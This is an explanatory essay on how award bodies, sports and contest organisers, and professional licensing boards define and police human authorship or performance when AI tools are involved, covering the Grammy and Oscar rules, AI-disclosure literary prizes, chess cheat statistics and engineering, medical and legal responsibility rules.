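A ban on AI assistance, read literally, would disqualify a poet who asked a chatbot for a rhyme. A ban on AI-generated material is narrower, but the organiser still has to decide how small a piece counts. Rie Kudan's novel *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* won the 2024 Akutagawa Prize, Japan's best-known award for new writers. Kudan had used ChatGPT for the replies that an AI system gives in the story. She first guessed that this affected about 5% of the book, then put it at about one page out of 143. She kept the prize, but a complete ban would have disqualified the novel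 because of that page.

In 2026, accusations that authors had secretly used AI arose around the Caine, Commonwealth and Goncourt prizes. Such an accusation can do an author more harm when a prize has stricter rules on AI.

### The Grammy rule, clause by clause

The Recording Academy's rules for the 69th Grammys, which it will present in February 2027, start with who can win. Only human creators may enter, be nominees or receive an award, and a work with no human authorship cannot compete in any category. A work that contains some AI-generated material can compete on three conditions:

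1. **Amount.** The human authorship must be "meaningful and more than de minimis". The Recording Academy defines de minimis but not "meaningful", which presumably sets a higher bar, since otherwise the word would add nothing.
2. **Relevance.** The human authorship must be in the thing that the category rewards. A songwriting entry needs it in the music or the lyrics, and a performance entry needs it in the performance. A superb human lyric therefore can't make up for the lack of a human performer.
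3. **Credit.** The authors of AI material can't be nominated or win for that portion of the work, though they remain eligible for anything else they contributed.

The condition on credit resembles the Recording Academy's older rule on samples, which are pieces of earlier recordings reused in new ones. A song with a sample can win a songwriting Grammy, but the writers of the sampled material get no share of the award. The comparison is imperfect because a sample has known writers, whereas the U.S. Copyright Office would say that AI-generated material has no author. The Recording Academy probably counts the person who prompted the system as the author. If so, someone who only wrote prompts could not win a Grammy.

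The Recording Academy is more lenient than the Copyright Office about translation. When lyrics are released in translation, it always treats the original writer as the eligible writer. So a lyricist who wrote in Japanese and had AI translate the lyrics into English would apparently still be eligible, although the Copyright Office would not register an English memoir made the same way.

The Recording Academy decides at its "sole discretion" whether the human share of an entry is large enough. It can require whoever submitted a recording, or whoever owns the rights, to supply any information it considers necessary to check eligibility. If the relevant human share is too small for one category, the Academy can disqualify the entry from that category, but the song can still compete in other categories. It can also disqualify an entry over incorrect or incomplete information, and revoke a nomination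 or a Grammy if it finds that the entry broke the rules.

### One song in several categories

Suppose a woman writes the words and melody of a pop song, a human producer records the backing, and an AI system generates the lead vocal. Whether the song is eligible for an award depends on the category.

| Category | Whom it honours | Could the song compete? |
|---|---|---|
| Song of the Year | Songwriters | Yes, because a human wrote the words and the melody |
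| Best Pop Solo Performance | The artist | No, because no human sang |
| Best New Artist | The artist, mainly for performance | No, because the singer is not human and the category excludes songwriters as such |
| Best Pop Duo/Group Performance | The artists | Doubtful, even if a human band plays behind the AI voice |
| Record of the Year | Artist, producers and engineers | Unclear |

In the duo and group category, eligibility depends on the whole group's performance, not on the lead vocal, so the human band could argue that its playing is a meaningful human contribution to that performance. The Recording Academy could reply that listeners would take the singer to be the performer, and because it has discretion, it would probably prevail.

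In Record of the Year, voters mainly consider performance, production and engineering. The producer's work is relevant to the category, so the recording might qualify without a human singer, but the examples in the AI rule cover only songwriting and performance. The category does not honour songwriters, so the songwriter would not share in a win.

If AI wrote the melody as well, the woman could still win Song of the Year for her lyrics alone, and nobody would receive an award for the melody. A song must have both music and lyrics to enter a songwriting category, but the human authorship can be in the music "and/or" the lyrics.

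### The Oscars: three tests in one film

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences first adopted a rule on AI in 2025. Under its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*, the use of generative AI or similar software should "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of being nominated. In choosing a winner, voters should consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship". Earlier that year there had been debate about *The Brutalist*, whose makers had used AI to improve two actors' Hungarian accents (OPB, *Oscar voters actually need to watch the nominated movies now*, 2025).

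That wording still applies to the 99th Oscars, which cover films released in 2026, as PetaPixel's *The Oscar Must Go to a Human for Performances and Writing* (2026) confirms. The film academy has added firmer rules for acting and writing. Under the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), an acting role is eligible only if the film's legal billing credits it and it was "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and screenplays must be human-authored. The film academy can also ask for more information about how a production used AI and what its human authors did.

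A film can therefore face one test for its actors, another for its script and a third for everything else. The third sets no minimum amount of human work, so a film could still compete for the visual effects Oscar if AI generated most of its effects. Voters would decide how much the lack of human work mattered. The Recording Academy, by contrast, can remove an entry with too little human work before voting begins.

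The film academy tells voters not to penalise the use of AI but to consider how much of the creative authorship was human. Voters may struggle to do both, because the more an AI system decided, the less a human did. In visual effects, members must watch three-minute "before and after" reels before the final vote. These reels show what changed in a shot but not necessarily who chose the change.

The acting rule would probably not have excluded Adrien Brody, who won Best Actor in 2025 for *The Brutalist*, because he performed the role himself. The company Respeecher's technology refined his accent and pronunciation, according to Creative Bloq's *Does the Oscars' AI ban really mean anything?* (2026). However, the rule states no limit on such adjustments, and if AI had also altered his timing and facial expressions, it would be much harder to show that he had "demonstrably" performed the role.

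### Why consent is a separate requirement

Two cases dominated the discussion of the acting rule, and in both the performance would be ineligible whether or not anyone had consented. Tilly Norwood is a synthetic performer created by the production company Particle6. In March, Norwood's Instagram account announced that the character couldn't wait to go to the Oscars, according to NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026). No human performs as Norwood, so there is nobody whose consent could matter.

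The other case is an independent film with an AI-generated version of Val Kilmer, who died in 2025. His family agreed to it, according to Style Rave's *The Oscars Recently Banned AI Actors And Scripts*. Their consent may answer the ethical objection to recreating him, but Kilmer still did not perform the role. The rule also refers to the consent of the humans who performed.

The film academy's announcement gives no reason for the consent requirement, but it seems most useful where AI builds a new performance out of real acting. For example, a studio could feed an actress's old footage into an AI system and generate scenes for a film she has never heard of. The studio could argue that a human had performed everything the system drew on, and voters could then nominate her for a role she never agreed to play. The consent requirement prevents this without anyone having to decide how human the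 result is.

The requirement also matches the actors' contract. The Next Web's *The Academy has not banned AI from the Oscars* explains that the agreement after the 2023 actors' strike requires studios to get explicit permission before creating a digital replica of a performer.

The wording still does not clearly protect a star if AI puts the star's face on a stand-in's performance, because the stand-in performed the scene and consented to do so.

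### Who counts as a screenwriter

The film academy's announcement does not define "human-authored". The Writers Guild of America, the union for American screenwriters, defines a writer in its 2023 contract with the studios as a person. Text that an AI system produces therefore can't earn a screenwriting credit, and studios can't use it to reduce what writers are paid.

This protects writers well, but it doesn't show the film academy how much of a script a human wrote. Suppose a studio gives a writer an AI-generated draft and she reworks it. The draft doesn't count as anybody's writing, so she may get sole credit even if much of the dialogue is unchanged. Her credit in the legal billing would then hide the AI contribution. The Oscar rules require a human-authored screenplay as well as a credit, but the cut-off for human authorship is unknown. Creative Bloq raises the same case and questions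 how anyone would detect it.

### Prizes that allow AI and ask for disclosure

Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, a short-story prize, has accepted AI-assisted work for years, and such a story first won in 2022. Its 13th edition, in 2026, received 2,107 entries, of which the organisers counted 491, or 23%, as partly made with AI. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. Four winners are too few to show that AI gives writers an advantage, and these three used it very differently, as Yu describes:

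- Shamizui, who won the grand prize, apparently took only the name of a fictional disease from an AI system.
- En Shijima said that working with AI felt more like "choosing" than "writing".
- Rino Takinouchi began with material from ChatGPT, corrected its confused pronouns and broken logic, changed the ending and added passages about gene editing.

The organisers put all three in the same category. The Copyright Office would treat them differently. Shamizui would have nothing to disclose, while Takinouchi could claim copyright only in what he or she had added or changed. A disclosure rule is informative only if readers learn what the AI system did, as well as that the author used one.

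France's Prix Pascal (2026) asks for more detail. Entrants submit a "seed" of about 4,000 characters that sets out the idea, a 300,000-character manuscript in French, and a technical file that declares the model and the agents or prompt they used. The jury treats the choice of tool as information, not as grounds for elimination. Both companies and individuals can enter, which is unusual for a literary prize. The prize opened for entries in October and plans to name its first winner in early December.

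According to the Prix Pascal's manifesto, the jury judges conception, meaning the author's choice of form, constraint and order for the material. The reasoning is that what machines can do changes every year, but authors remain answerable for their decisions. The technical file must also describe the method well enough for another writer to reuse it. Patent law likewise requires both conception and disclosure.

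Dancey-Downs (2026), in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, called the prize a "dispiriting provocation". She objected that someone could win after typing a prompt into ChatGPT, and that the prompts would prove a machine had done the writing. The entry conditions allow this because they set no minimum amount of human work. The judging criteria make it less likely, because the jury rewards the author's decisions and a one-line prompt involves few of them. Dancey-Downs also objects that AI companies trained their models on books without their authors' permission, which disclosure by entrants does not address.

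The organisers argue that AI is already present in manuscripts and bookshops, often without anyone admitting it. They also want to reach people whose schooling, illness or disability has kept them from writing. Neither argument requires a separate prize, but one at least spares these entrants from competing with novelists who wrote every sentence.

In 2021 a Slovak award for the best original poetry book went to a collection credited to "Liza Gennart", a language model that Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák had trained on 2,108 Slovak works. They selected the poems and edited them lightly.

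Commercial awards have a further reason to ask about AI, because agencies also use it to make the films that present their entries to the jury. D&AD's *Integrity policy*, which the British advertising and design organisation will apply from its 2027 awards, covers both the work and these materials. Entrants must declare which AI tools they used, what they used them for and whether AI-generated material appears in the final output. A senior person at the agency signs the declaration and accepts accountability for it, much as an author does at a journal. D&AD may disqualify undisclosed AI-generated work even after judging. For serious breaches it may revoke awards, publicise the disqualification and temporarily ban the entrant. Entrants can respond before D&AD decides but can't appeal afterwards.

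### Whether "meaningful" can be measured

A common complaint about rules like the Grammys' is that they don't define how much human work is "meaningful". A songwriter who keeps a third of an AI-generated lyric and rewrites the rest can't tell from the rules whether the song qualifies. The Oscars' wording is even vaguer. One critic quoted by Creative Bloq called the new rules "performative signalling" because nobody can tell for certain whether a writer used AI.

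Award bodies can reply that they have always judged matters of degree. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences told NPR that its rules have always evolved alongside technology such as sound, colour and computer-generated imagery. Its separate rule for international films requires the submitting country to confirm that creative control was "largely in the hands of" its citizens, residents or refugees, but sets no percentage. The Recording Academy recognises a featured artist only for a significant contribution "beyond accompaniment". Choosing the best of five fine performances also takes finer judgement than deciding whether a human did a meaningful share of one.

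The Recording Academy does use numbers where it can. More than 66% of an album's playing time must be new recordings, and a songwriter needs more than 20% of the playing time to share in Album of the Year. Timing the tracks is enough to check both rules. The human share of a lyric is harder to measure by counting words, because a writer may improve a verse most by cutting half of it. Kudan's two estimates suggest that even an honest author may not know the human share of a work.

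The reply is less convincing about evidence. Voters can hear whether a featured singer did more than accompany, but however good their judgement is, they have to rely on the entrant's disclosure to tell whether a melody came from a prompt.

Vague wording also leaves honest entrants unsure whether their work qualifies. The Recording Academy could follow the example of its new category for Asian pop, which requires "meaningful use" of an Asian language and specifies that isolated words, ad-libs and brief phrases are not enough. A similar list for AI might exclude an AI-generated lyric in which the songwriter changed a few words and admit one in which she wrote the chorus. There would still be hard cases, but most songwriters would know before entering whether they were eligible.

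## Sports and contests: performance without outside help

Sport defines the human part of a performance by who decided and acted during play, because an official such as a chess arbiter can watch the whole game. Voters for a literary prize see only the finished book and have to trust the author about how she wrote it. The quality of the result hardly matters in sport, so a chess player who copies perfect moves from a phone forfeits the game, while a win full of blunders still counts.

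Sports that expect unaided performance still allow some help. A golfer has a caddie and a boxer has a corner team, so disagreements are mostly about which help to forbid.

### The rules in four sports

FIDE, the international chess federation, bars players from using "any notes, sources of information or advice" during play under Article 11 of its *Laws of Chess*. A comment in its *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) explains that this covers information received during the game from anyone or anything other than the player, such as a book, a coach or a spectator. The same rule forbids chess engines, which are programs that calculate moves.

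The FIA, motorsport's world governing body, states the rule for Formula 1 in a single sentence of its current sporting regulations, *Section B* (2026): "The driver must drive the F1 Car alone and unaided."

The Esports World Cup's *Global Rulebook* (2026) defines a player as someone who "actively plays" and gives a coach "only a supporting and advisory role". It treats cheat software and information abuse as forms of cheating.

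Programming contests come closest to stating what they protect, which is the contestant's own reasoning. AtCoder (2025), a Japanese contest site, bans generative AI that "substitutes your own reasoning" in understanding a problem, creating the logic or making decisions. Mike Mirzayanov of the contest site Codeforces used nearly the same words in 2024, though he let contestants use AI to generate routine code for reading input and printing output.

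### Preparation and play

All these rules apply during play, but competitors can usually use as much AI as they like beforehand. A chess player may train with an engine every day, and AtCoder lets contestants bring code that AI wrote before the contest began. Several common practices make it harder to separate preparation from play.

A chess grandmaster can find a strong opening with an engine, memorise twenty moves of it and play them at the board. This is within the rules even though none of the moves was her idea, but she would lose the game if she had written them on her palm. Under copyright law, by contrast, a songwriter who memorises an AI-generated lyric and then writes it down still owns no rights in it. Memorised openings are acceptable in chess because the opponent may prepare in the same way, and sooner or later the opponent plays something unexpected and the grandmaster has to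 think for herself.

Formula 1 teams use software during the race to work out when to change tyres, and engineers radio the decision to the driver. The driver is getting outside help during the race, but choosing when to stop isn't driving, and the team is also a competitor.

Advice about driving is harder to justify, and the FIA has changed its position on it. In September 2014 the race director, Charlie Whiting, used the "alone and unaided" rule to ban radio messages about the performance of the car or driver (Formula 1's *FIA to limit radio transmissions on car performance*, 2014). Engineers could no longer answer a driver who asked whether he was using the right torque map, which governs how the engine responds to the throttle (Formula 1's *FIA clarifies radio transmission restrictions*). For 2016 the FIA planned a list of 31 permitted messages (Motorsport Week's *FIA releases pit-to-driver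 radio restriction details*, 2015), but it dropped most of the limits in July 2016. The rule on driving unaided remained in force throughout, so its wording can't have determined which messages were allowed.

The 2026 Formula 1 cars get nearly half their power from electricity, but the battery can't hold enough for a whole lap. Algorithms control when the car uses the energy, and they learn from lap to lap. In qualifying at Spa, Oscar Piastri lost time on the straights to his teammate Lando Norris although their settings were virtually identical. Piastri called it "a pretty crap way of going racing" (Autosport's *Should the algorithms in F1 power units be banned?*). Norris had earlier said that he didn't want to overtake Lewis Hamilton but "my battery decided it did". The commentator Martin Brundle cited that remark in arguing that the cars may break the rule that drivers must drive unaided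 (F1i's *Brundle suggests F1’s new-era cars may be illegal by design*).

Nikolas Tombazis, the FIA's single-seater director, replied that drivers with a simple on-off button would use all their energy leaving the corners and run out even earlier on the straights. He also doubts that humans can control all the variables. These are good reasons to keep the software, but they also imply that the driver has help.

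Neil Houldey, an engineer at Piastri's team, McLaren, makes a better case in Autosport's *How driver talent still makes a big difference under F1 2026 rules*. He argues that the software reacts to how the driver uses the throttle and takes corners, so careful drivers gain, and that luck evens out over a season. That is a reason to trust the championship table, but it doesn't help a driver who loses out in one qualifying session because of an algorithm.

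If the FIA read "unaided" as excluding only help from outside the car, and treated the software as equipment like a gearbox, a car that steered itself would also comply, provided nobody sent it instructions. The sport will need some limit on what the equipment may control, which the current sentence doesn't set.

**Coaching during play.** A chess player can't consult a coach during a game. At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, contestants may talk only to their two teammates and designated staff. The Esports World Cup recognises an advisory coach as part of a team, alongside separate rules for each game. Where a coach may speak, the coach could pass on AI advice, and a referee who was listening couldn't tell it from the coach's own. The International Esports Federation's guidelines, summarised in its *World Esports AI Ethics Guidelines Research Report Released*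 (2026), include separate sets for training and for competition.

**Agents built in advance.** In a "capture the flag" contest, teams hack into deliberately vulnerable programs to find hidden text. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* explains that the best strategy had become tuning an AI agent instead of learning to hack, so the organisers banned all generative AI. Tuning an agent is preparation, like studying chess openings, but a grandmaster has to remember her preparation and play the moves herself, whereas the agent competes in the team's place. Organisers who freely allow AI beforehand therefore also have to specify who carries out the plan.

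### When the line moves

AtCoder has repeatedly changed its rules on AI use. In October 2025 it banned AI code completion from its algorithm contests because it judged that it could not enforce a rule allowing only some uses (AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025)). A contestant can type a comment describing the code she wants, and the completion tool may write it, so the comment works as a prompt.

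AtCoder's heuristic contests, in which people improve an approximate solution by trial and error, allowed AI for longer. From 29 August 2026, the short ones ban conversational AI too, though contestants may still use certain completion tools because the programs are long. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) explains that AI could now do most of the work from the problem statement alone, and that people could gain an advantage by paying for better models. AtCoder doesn't expect to keep tightening the rules forever. It is considering an official AI service with a fixed allowance for everyone, which would make using AI part of the skill being tested while keeping the contest equal.

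### How chess statistics detect an engine

A chess arbiter can't see what a player is thinking, but the player's moves are on record. The only statistical method FIDE currently approves compares them with the moves an engine would have chosen. Kenneth Regan, the computer scientist who designed the method, explains it in *Prof. Regan’s statistical system explained* (2025).

Stronger chess players choose an engine's top move more often. A player with a FIDE rating of 1400 is expected to choose it about 39% of the time, one rated 2100 about 50%, and one rated 2800, the level of the world's best, about 61%. The question is whether a player matches the engine too often for her rating.

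Suppose a 2100-rated player makes 250 moves. She should match the engine on about 125 of them, and she matches on 165. If every move were a coin flip, the number of matches would vary with a standard deviation of √(250 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.9. The z-score is the gap between observed and expected matches, measured in standard deviations:

z = (165 − 125) / 7.9 ≈ 5.1

An honest player would do this well by luck about once in five million tries.

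Real moves aren't coin flips, though, and the same 165 matches can mean very different things. The table uses Regan's figures, with agreement assumed to rise evenly with rating.

| Who made the 250 moves | Expected matches | Standard deviation | z | Chance of 165 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 2100, ordinary positions | 125 | 7.9 | 5.1 | 1 in 5 million |
| Rated 2100 but now as strong as a 2400 | 137 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 1 in 6,000 |
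| Rated 2800 | 153 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 1 in 20 |
| Rated 2100, but 100 positions had an obvious best move | 156 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 1 in 14 |

Regan's method has two stages for the reason given in the last row. A quick screening test compares each player with broad averages and can cover a tournament within an hour. The full test takes hours per game and estimates a probability for each move in each position. Most often, it finds that a player who looked suspicious had faced positions where the right move was easier to see.

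### Screening many players

A rare screening score is less alarming when thousands of people could have produced it. Regan estimates that FIDE events yield nearly 100,000 player results a year, so a one-in-30,000 score should turn up about three times a year among honest players. In 2023 his screening produced a far rarer score for a player rated in the 1400s who won only four points from nine games.

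FIDE sets its threshold high enough to allow for this. When statistics are the only evidence, it presumes cheating in over-the-board chess if a player's z-score is above 5.00. Luck produces such a score about once in 3.5 million cases, or once every 35 years at 100,000 results a year. A score of 2.50 can support other evidence but would be useless alone, since around 600 honest players a year would reach it.

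The online threshold is lower, at 4.25, because cheating is much more common online. Regan estimates that roughly one player in 10,000 cheats at the board, perhaps one in 5,000, compared with about one in 50 online. About one honest player in 30,000 would score 4 by luck. Among 30,000 players at the board, there would be about three cheats and one such innocent player, so a quarter of the people with that score could be innocent even if every cheat reached it. Among 30,000 online players, there would be about 600 cheats and still only one such innocent player.

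Once a player crosses the threshold and FIDE opens proceedings, she has to rebut the presumption, which is hard because she can't easily prove that she had no help. Her best answer may be the one in the second row of the table, that she is a fast-improving junior whose rating hasn't caught up. But FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on someone playing better than their rating, and it can punish serious false accusations.

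The method works because chess has an agreed rating for each player and a fixed standard for judging each move, while software that tries to detect AI-written text has neither. The method still misses careful cheats. A strong player who looks up two moves a game might make twelve lookups in 250 moves, and she would have found about half of those moves anyway. The other six or so raise her z-score by less than 1.

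### Searches, device bans and delays

Organisers try to prevent outside help. Under the Laws of Chess, a player who has an unapproved electronic device on them at the venue normally loses the game. Arbiters may have a player's clothes, bags and body searched, in private and by someone of the player's own gender. FIDE's regulations bar players from bringing smart glasses, watches, pens and wallets into the hall, and treat refusing a scan as a violation. When a FIDE committee proposed searches, it accepted that players would have to give up some convenience and privacy to protect their own interests (FIDE's *Annex 34*).

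The ICPC controls the equipment. Each team of three gets one computer, and nobody may bring a calculator, a printed page or any software that staff haven't approved. Many chess organisers delay the live broadcast of moves, often by about 15 minutes, so that an accomplice at home sees each position too late to help.

The case of Igors Rausis combined several of these safeguards. Rausis was a grandmaster whose rating had climbed to nearly 2700 by the age of 58, when most players are declining, and FIDE officials were already watching his results because of Regan's statistics. At a tournament in Strasbourg in July 2019, officials found a phone in a toilet he had used. A photograph showed him holding a phone in a cubicle, and he admitted in writing that he had used one during a game. The phone and the confession made the case easy to decide, and FIDE banned him for six years and took away his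 grandmaster title.

Organisers of online contests may first have to establish who is playing. After allegations of cheating in a match of the video game VALORANT, its publisher, Riot Games, permanently banned one player from teams in its competitions (*Competitive Ruling*). It banned a second person for a year because they had supplied a false picture of the player and tried to help her give false information during a verification check.

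### AI at the mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, who enter in national teams of up to six and sit two supervised papers. AI systems can't be contestants, but companies run their models on the problems. In 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. In July 2026 a model from RedNote, the Chinese social media company also known as Xiaohongshu, earned the first perfect score by an AI system (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). A Huawei system also earned full marks, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026).

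AI companies' scores don't enter the students' ranking at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025 the olympiad's own graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its answers. The organisers said that a correct proof is correct whoever produces it, but that they couldn't verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. Graders can mark an AI system's answers the same way as a student's, but the students also worked under an invigilator's supervision.

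No student lost an International Mathematical Olympiad medal to an AI system, and the medals still show what a teenager can do in nine hours with pen and paper. Chess engines overtook the world champion long ago, and people kept playing.

### Why the definition needs an event

To be the agent of a sporting result, a person has to choose and act during a fixed period, under the same restrictions as everyone else. She doesn't have to be original, or to understand what she does in the way an author at STOC must understand a proof. A chess player can memorise twenty opening moves from an engine and play them without knowing why they are good.

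A ban on outside help only makes sense when play has a beginning and an end and somebody is watching. Licensing boards rely on supervised examinations for similar reasons. Writing a novel has no set start. Its author may think of the ending in the shower, take a subplot from a friend and cut a chapter because an editor told her to, and all of this is ordinary authorship. A ban on "sources of information or advice" would rule out libraries. A publisher could make novelists write under supervision, but the resulting books would mostly show who writes well under those conditions, which isn't what readers want from a novel.

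Contests that people enter from home have different rules on AI. COMAP (2025), which runs mathematical modelling contests, lets student teams use AI for everything from building the model to writing the report, if they disclose it. AtCoder has kept its ban for shorter contests, where entrants have less time to cheat. For its long heuristic contests, which can last more than a week, it plans one division in which people may use AI and another for humans only. Nobody can watch the humans-only entrants for that long, so the division will depend heavily on their honesty.

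## Licensing boards: personal judgement and signature

Like a chess arbiter, a licensing board checks what a person can do without help, but only until she qualifies. She may then practise for decades with whatever tools she likes, and the board may look closely at her work only if somebody complains.

NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a template that the national council of American engineering boards offers to state legislatures, bases a licence on an individual's qualifications and makes it non-transferable. After a hearing, the board can fine or suspend the licence holder, or revoke the licence. The journals' objection to AI authors applies here too, even though an AI system might pass the written examination. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) states that AI "cannot be held accountable".

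Boards have never required professionals to produce everything themselves. Junior staff draft plans, nurses take histories and paralegals find cases. The licensed person has to judge whether their work is good enough to rely on, and by signing she tells the public that she has done so.

### Why accountants went back to the examination hall

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body with about half a million students worldwide, introduced remote examinations during the Covid pandemic. In December 2025 it announced that it would end them from March 2026, except in special circumstances. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the *Financial Times* that methods of cheating were developing faster than the safeguards. A candidate who can photograph a question and read a chatbot's answer may pass without knowing accountancy.

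An accountant who can't recognise a wrong figure unaided can't check an AI system's figures either, which is a reason to examine candidates without AI even though they will have it at work. The content of the exam papers is more open to the objection that it tests the wrong skill, since recalling a rule is different from spotting a plausible mistake in somebody else's accounts. The change is also harder on candidates who live far from a test centre.

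### Responsible charge

NCEES defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. An engineer's seal is a stamp marking a document as a professional's work. A board can discipline an engineer for allowing its use on plans that neither she nor anyone under her responsible charge prepared.

The definition doesn't mention AI. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has an ethics board that applies the profession's code to invented cases. One of these, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an environmental engineer whose mentor used to check the engineer's drafts but has retired, so the engineer uses AI for two jobs for one client.

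The first job is a report on a groundwater contaminant. The engineer gathers the information, has an AI system draft the text, checks key facts against journal articles and searches for copied phrases. The second is a set of plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer gives the AI system's design only a cursory review and adjusts a few elements to suit the site. The client finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations require.

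The ethics board accepted the engineer's use of AI to draft the report because the engineer had checked the draft as carefully as an intern's work. But it objected that the engineer had put the client's confidential information into a public tool without permission and had left out technical citations. It also found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge over the plans, though it did not consider using the drafting tool unethical in itself.

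The opinion is less clear about disclosure. In its discussion, the ethics board treats AI's large role in both documents as something the engineer should have disclosed, but it concludes that engineers have no such duty unless their contract requires it. Journals, by contrast, require disclosure. The board's conclusion makes some sense for engineering, because the client is paying for the engineer's judgement and can hold her responsible for it whatever software she used.

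The opinion is harder to reconcile with the society's own definition of responsible charge. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* excludes reviewing documents after their preparation without involvement in the design. Read strictly, this means an engineer could not take responsible charge of a design that an AI system produced by itself, however thoroughly they checked it. The ethics board answers that an engineer should treat the system like an intern by setting guidelines and constraints at the start, then challenging the output.

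State rules differ on this point. The California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge* requires only that the engineer "makes or reviews and approves" the engineering decisions. If an engineer had an AI system design a complete steel frame and then spent a week checking every connection, she would have a fair argument in California that she was in responsible charge. NSPE's position would count against her unless she had shaped the design beforehand.

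She would face stricter requirements in North Carolina. In July 2025, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved guidelines on AI that require her to control the input data, oversee the work in progress and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. She should also keep records that demonstrate responsible charge. She can therefore use AI to save time, but not to produce work she couldn't do herself. If the system found a lighter frame by a method she couldn't follow, she could not seal it, even if tests showed that it was sound. This might keep some good designs from being built, but someone will always be able to explain the designs that are.

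Other boards have asked for less. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI as a software tool and holds licensees responsible for anything they sign and seal. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent its licensees NCEES's 2025 position statement on AI, which calls for independent checks of AI output, but explained in its covering letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), that the state has not adopted the statement as law.

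### Doctors must have a reason

Medical boards start from the same principle. The Federation of State Medical Boards says in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) that its members regulate physicians, not tools, and that the physician is ultimately responsible for using AI and for any harm that results.

A doctor who follows an AI system's recommendation must be ready to give a rationale. Without one, her treatment may fall short of the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be". If she departs from the recommendation, she must document her reasons. Some systems are too complex for anyone to explain step by step, and the federation doesn't want to forbid them. A doctor who uses one should offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output and explain why following or ignoring that output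 meets the standard of care.

This tests the doctor's reasoning, so a lucky guess fails. Its weakness is that a doctor can often come up with reasons afterwards for something she accepted without thinking. Having to justify disagreement may also push her towards agreeing, because if she overrules the software and is wrong, there is a written record of her mistake.

The 2024 policy assumes that a physician is using the tool. In May 2026, the FSMB announced a new workgroup to draft guidance, with particular emphasis on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct supervision (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*). At its annual meeting, the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, adopted a policy opposing autonomous AI as a substitute for physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards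 in coverage*.

### Lawyers answer for what they file

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand the tools well enough to use them competently, protect clients' confidences, supervise their staff's use of AI and check what they submit to a court. How much they need to check depends on the tool and the task. They may not rely on AI alone for work that calls for professional judgement. Lawyers who bill by the hour can charge for the time they spend prompting the system and reviewing its draft, but not for the time it saves them. The opinion is advisory, and each state enforces its own rules.

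Courts had begun to punish lawyers before the opinion appeared. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyer Steven Schwartz researched a brief with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases it cited. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, and ordered them to write to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion.

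Under the federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. LoDuca could not defend himself by saying that a colleague or a chatbot had done the research. Castel wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. He penalized the lawyers both for the original error and for standing by the invented cases after the airline and the court had questioned them.

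### Statutes that keep some acts for people

Illinois and Nevada go beyond holding the signer responsible and forbid AI from doing certain work. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and for support such as preparing notes, provided they take full responsibility for it. They may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect clients' emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it generates. Fines reach $10,000 per violation.

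Nevada's AB 406, also from 2025, bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental or behavioural health care, and prohibits licensed providers from using one to deliver that care directly. Penalties can reach $15,000.

California's AB 489, which took effect in January 2026, protects professional titles rather than regulating the practice itself. Developers and operators may not use words, letters or design features implying that a licensed health professional is behind an AI system's advice. The quality of the advice does not affect whether a chatbot breaks this law, so one that calls itself "Dr" would break it even if its advice were excellent.

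These statutes are easiest to apply to products sold as therapy. Illinois exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. Someone who talks to a general-purpose chatbot about a bereavement every night may be getting something very like therapy from a product that never claimed to provide it.

### Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions

Utah, by contrast, launched a pilot in January 2026 in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), it was the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in such medical decisions. The system can renew a licensed provider's existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it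 can't start or change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

Utah used its power to suspend rules for companies testing AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

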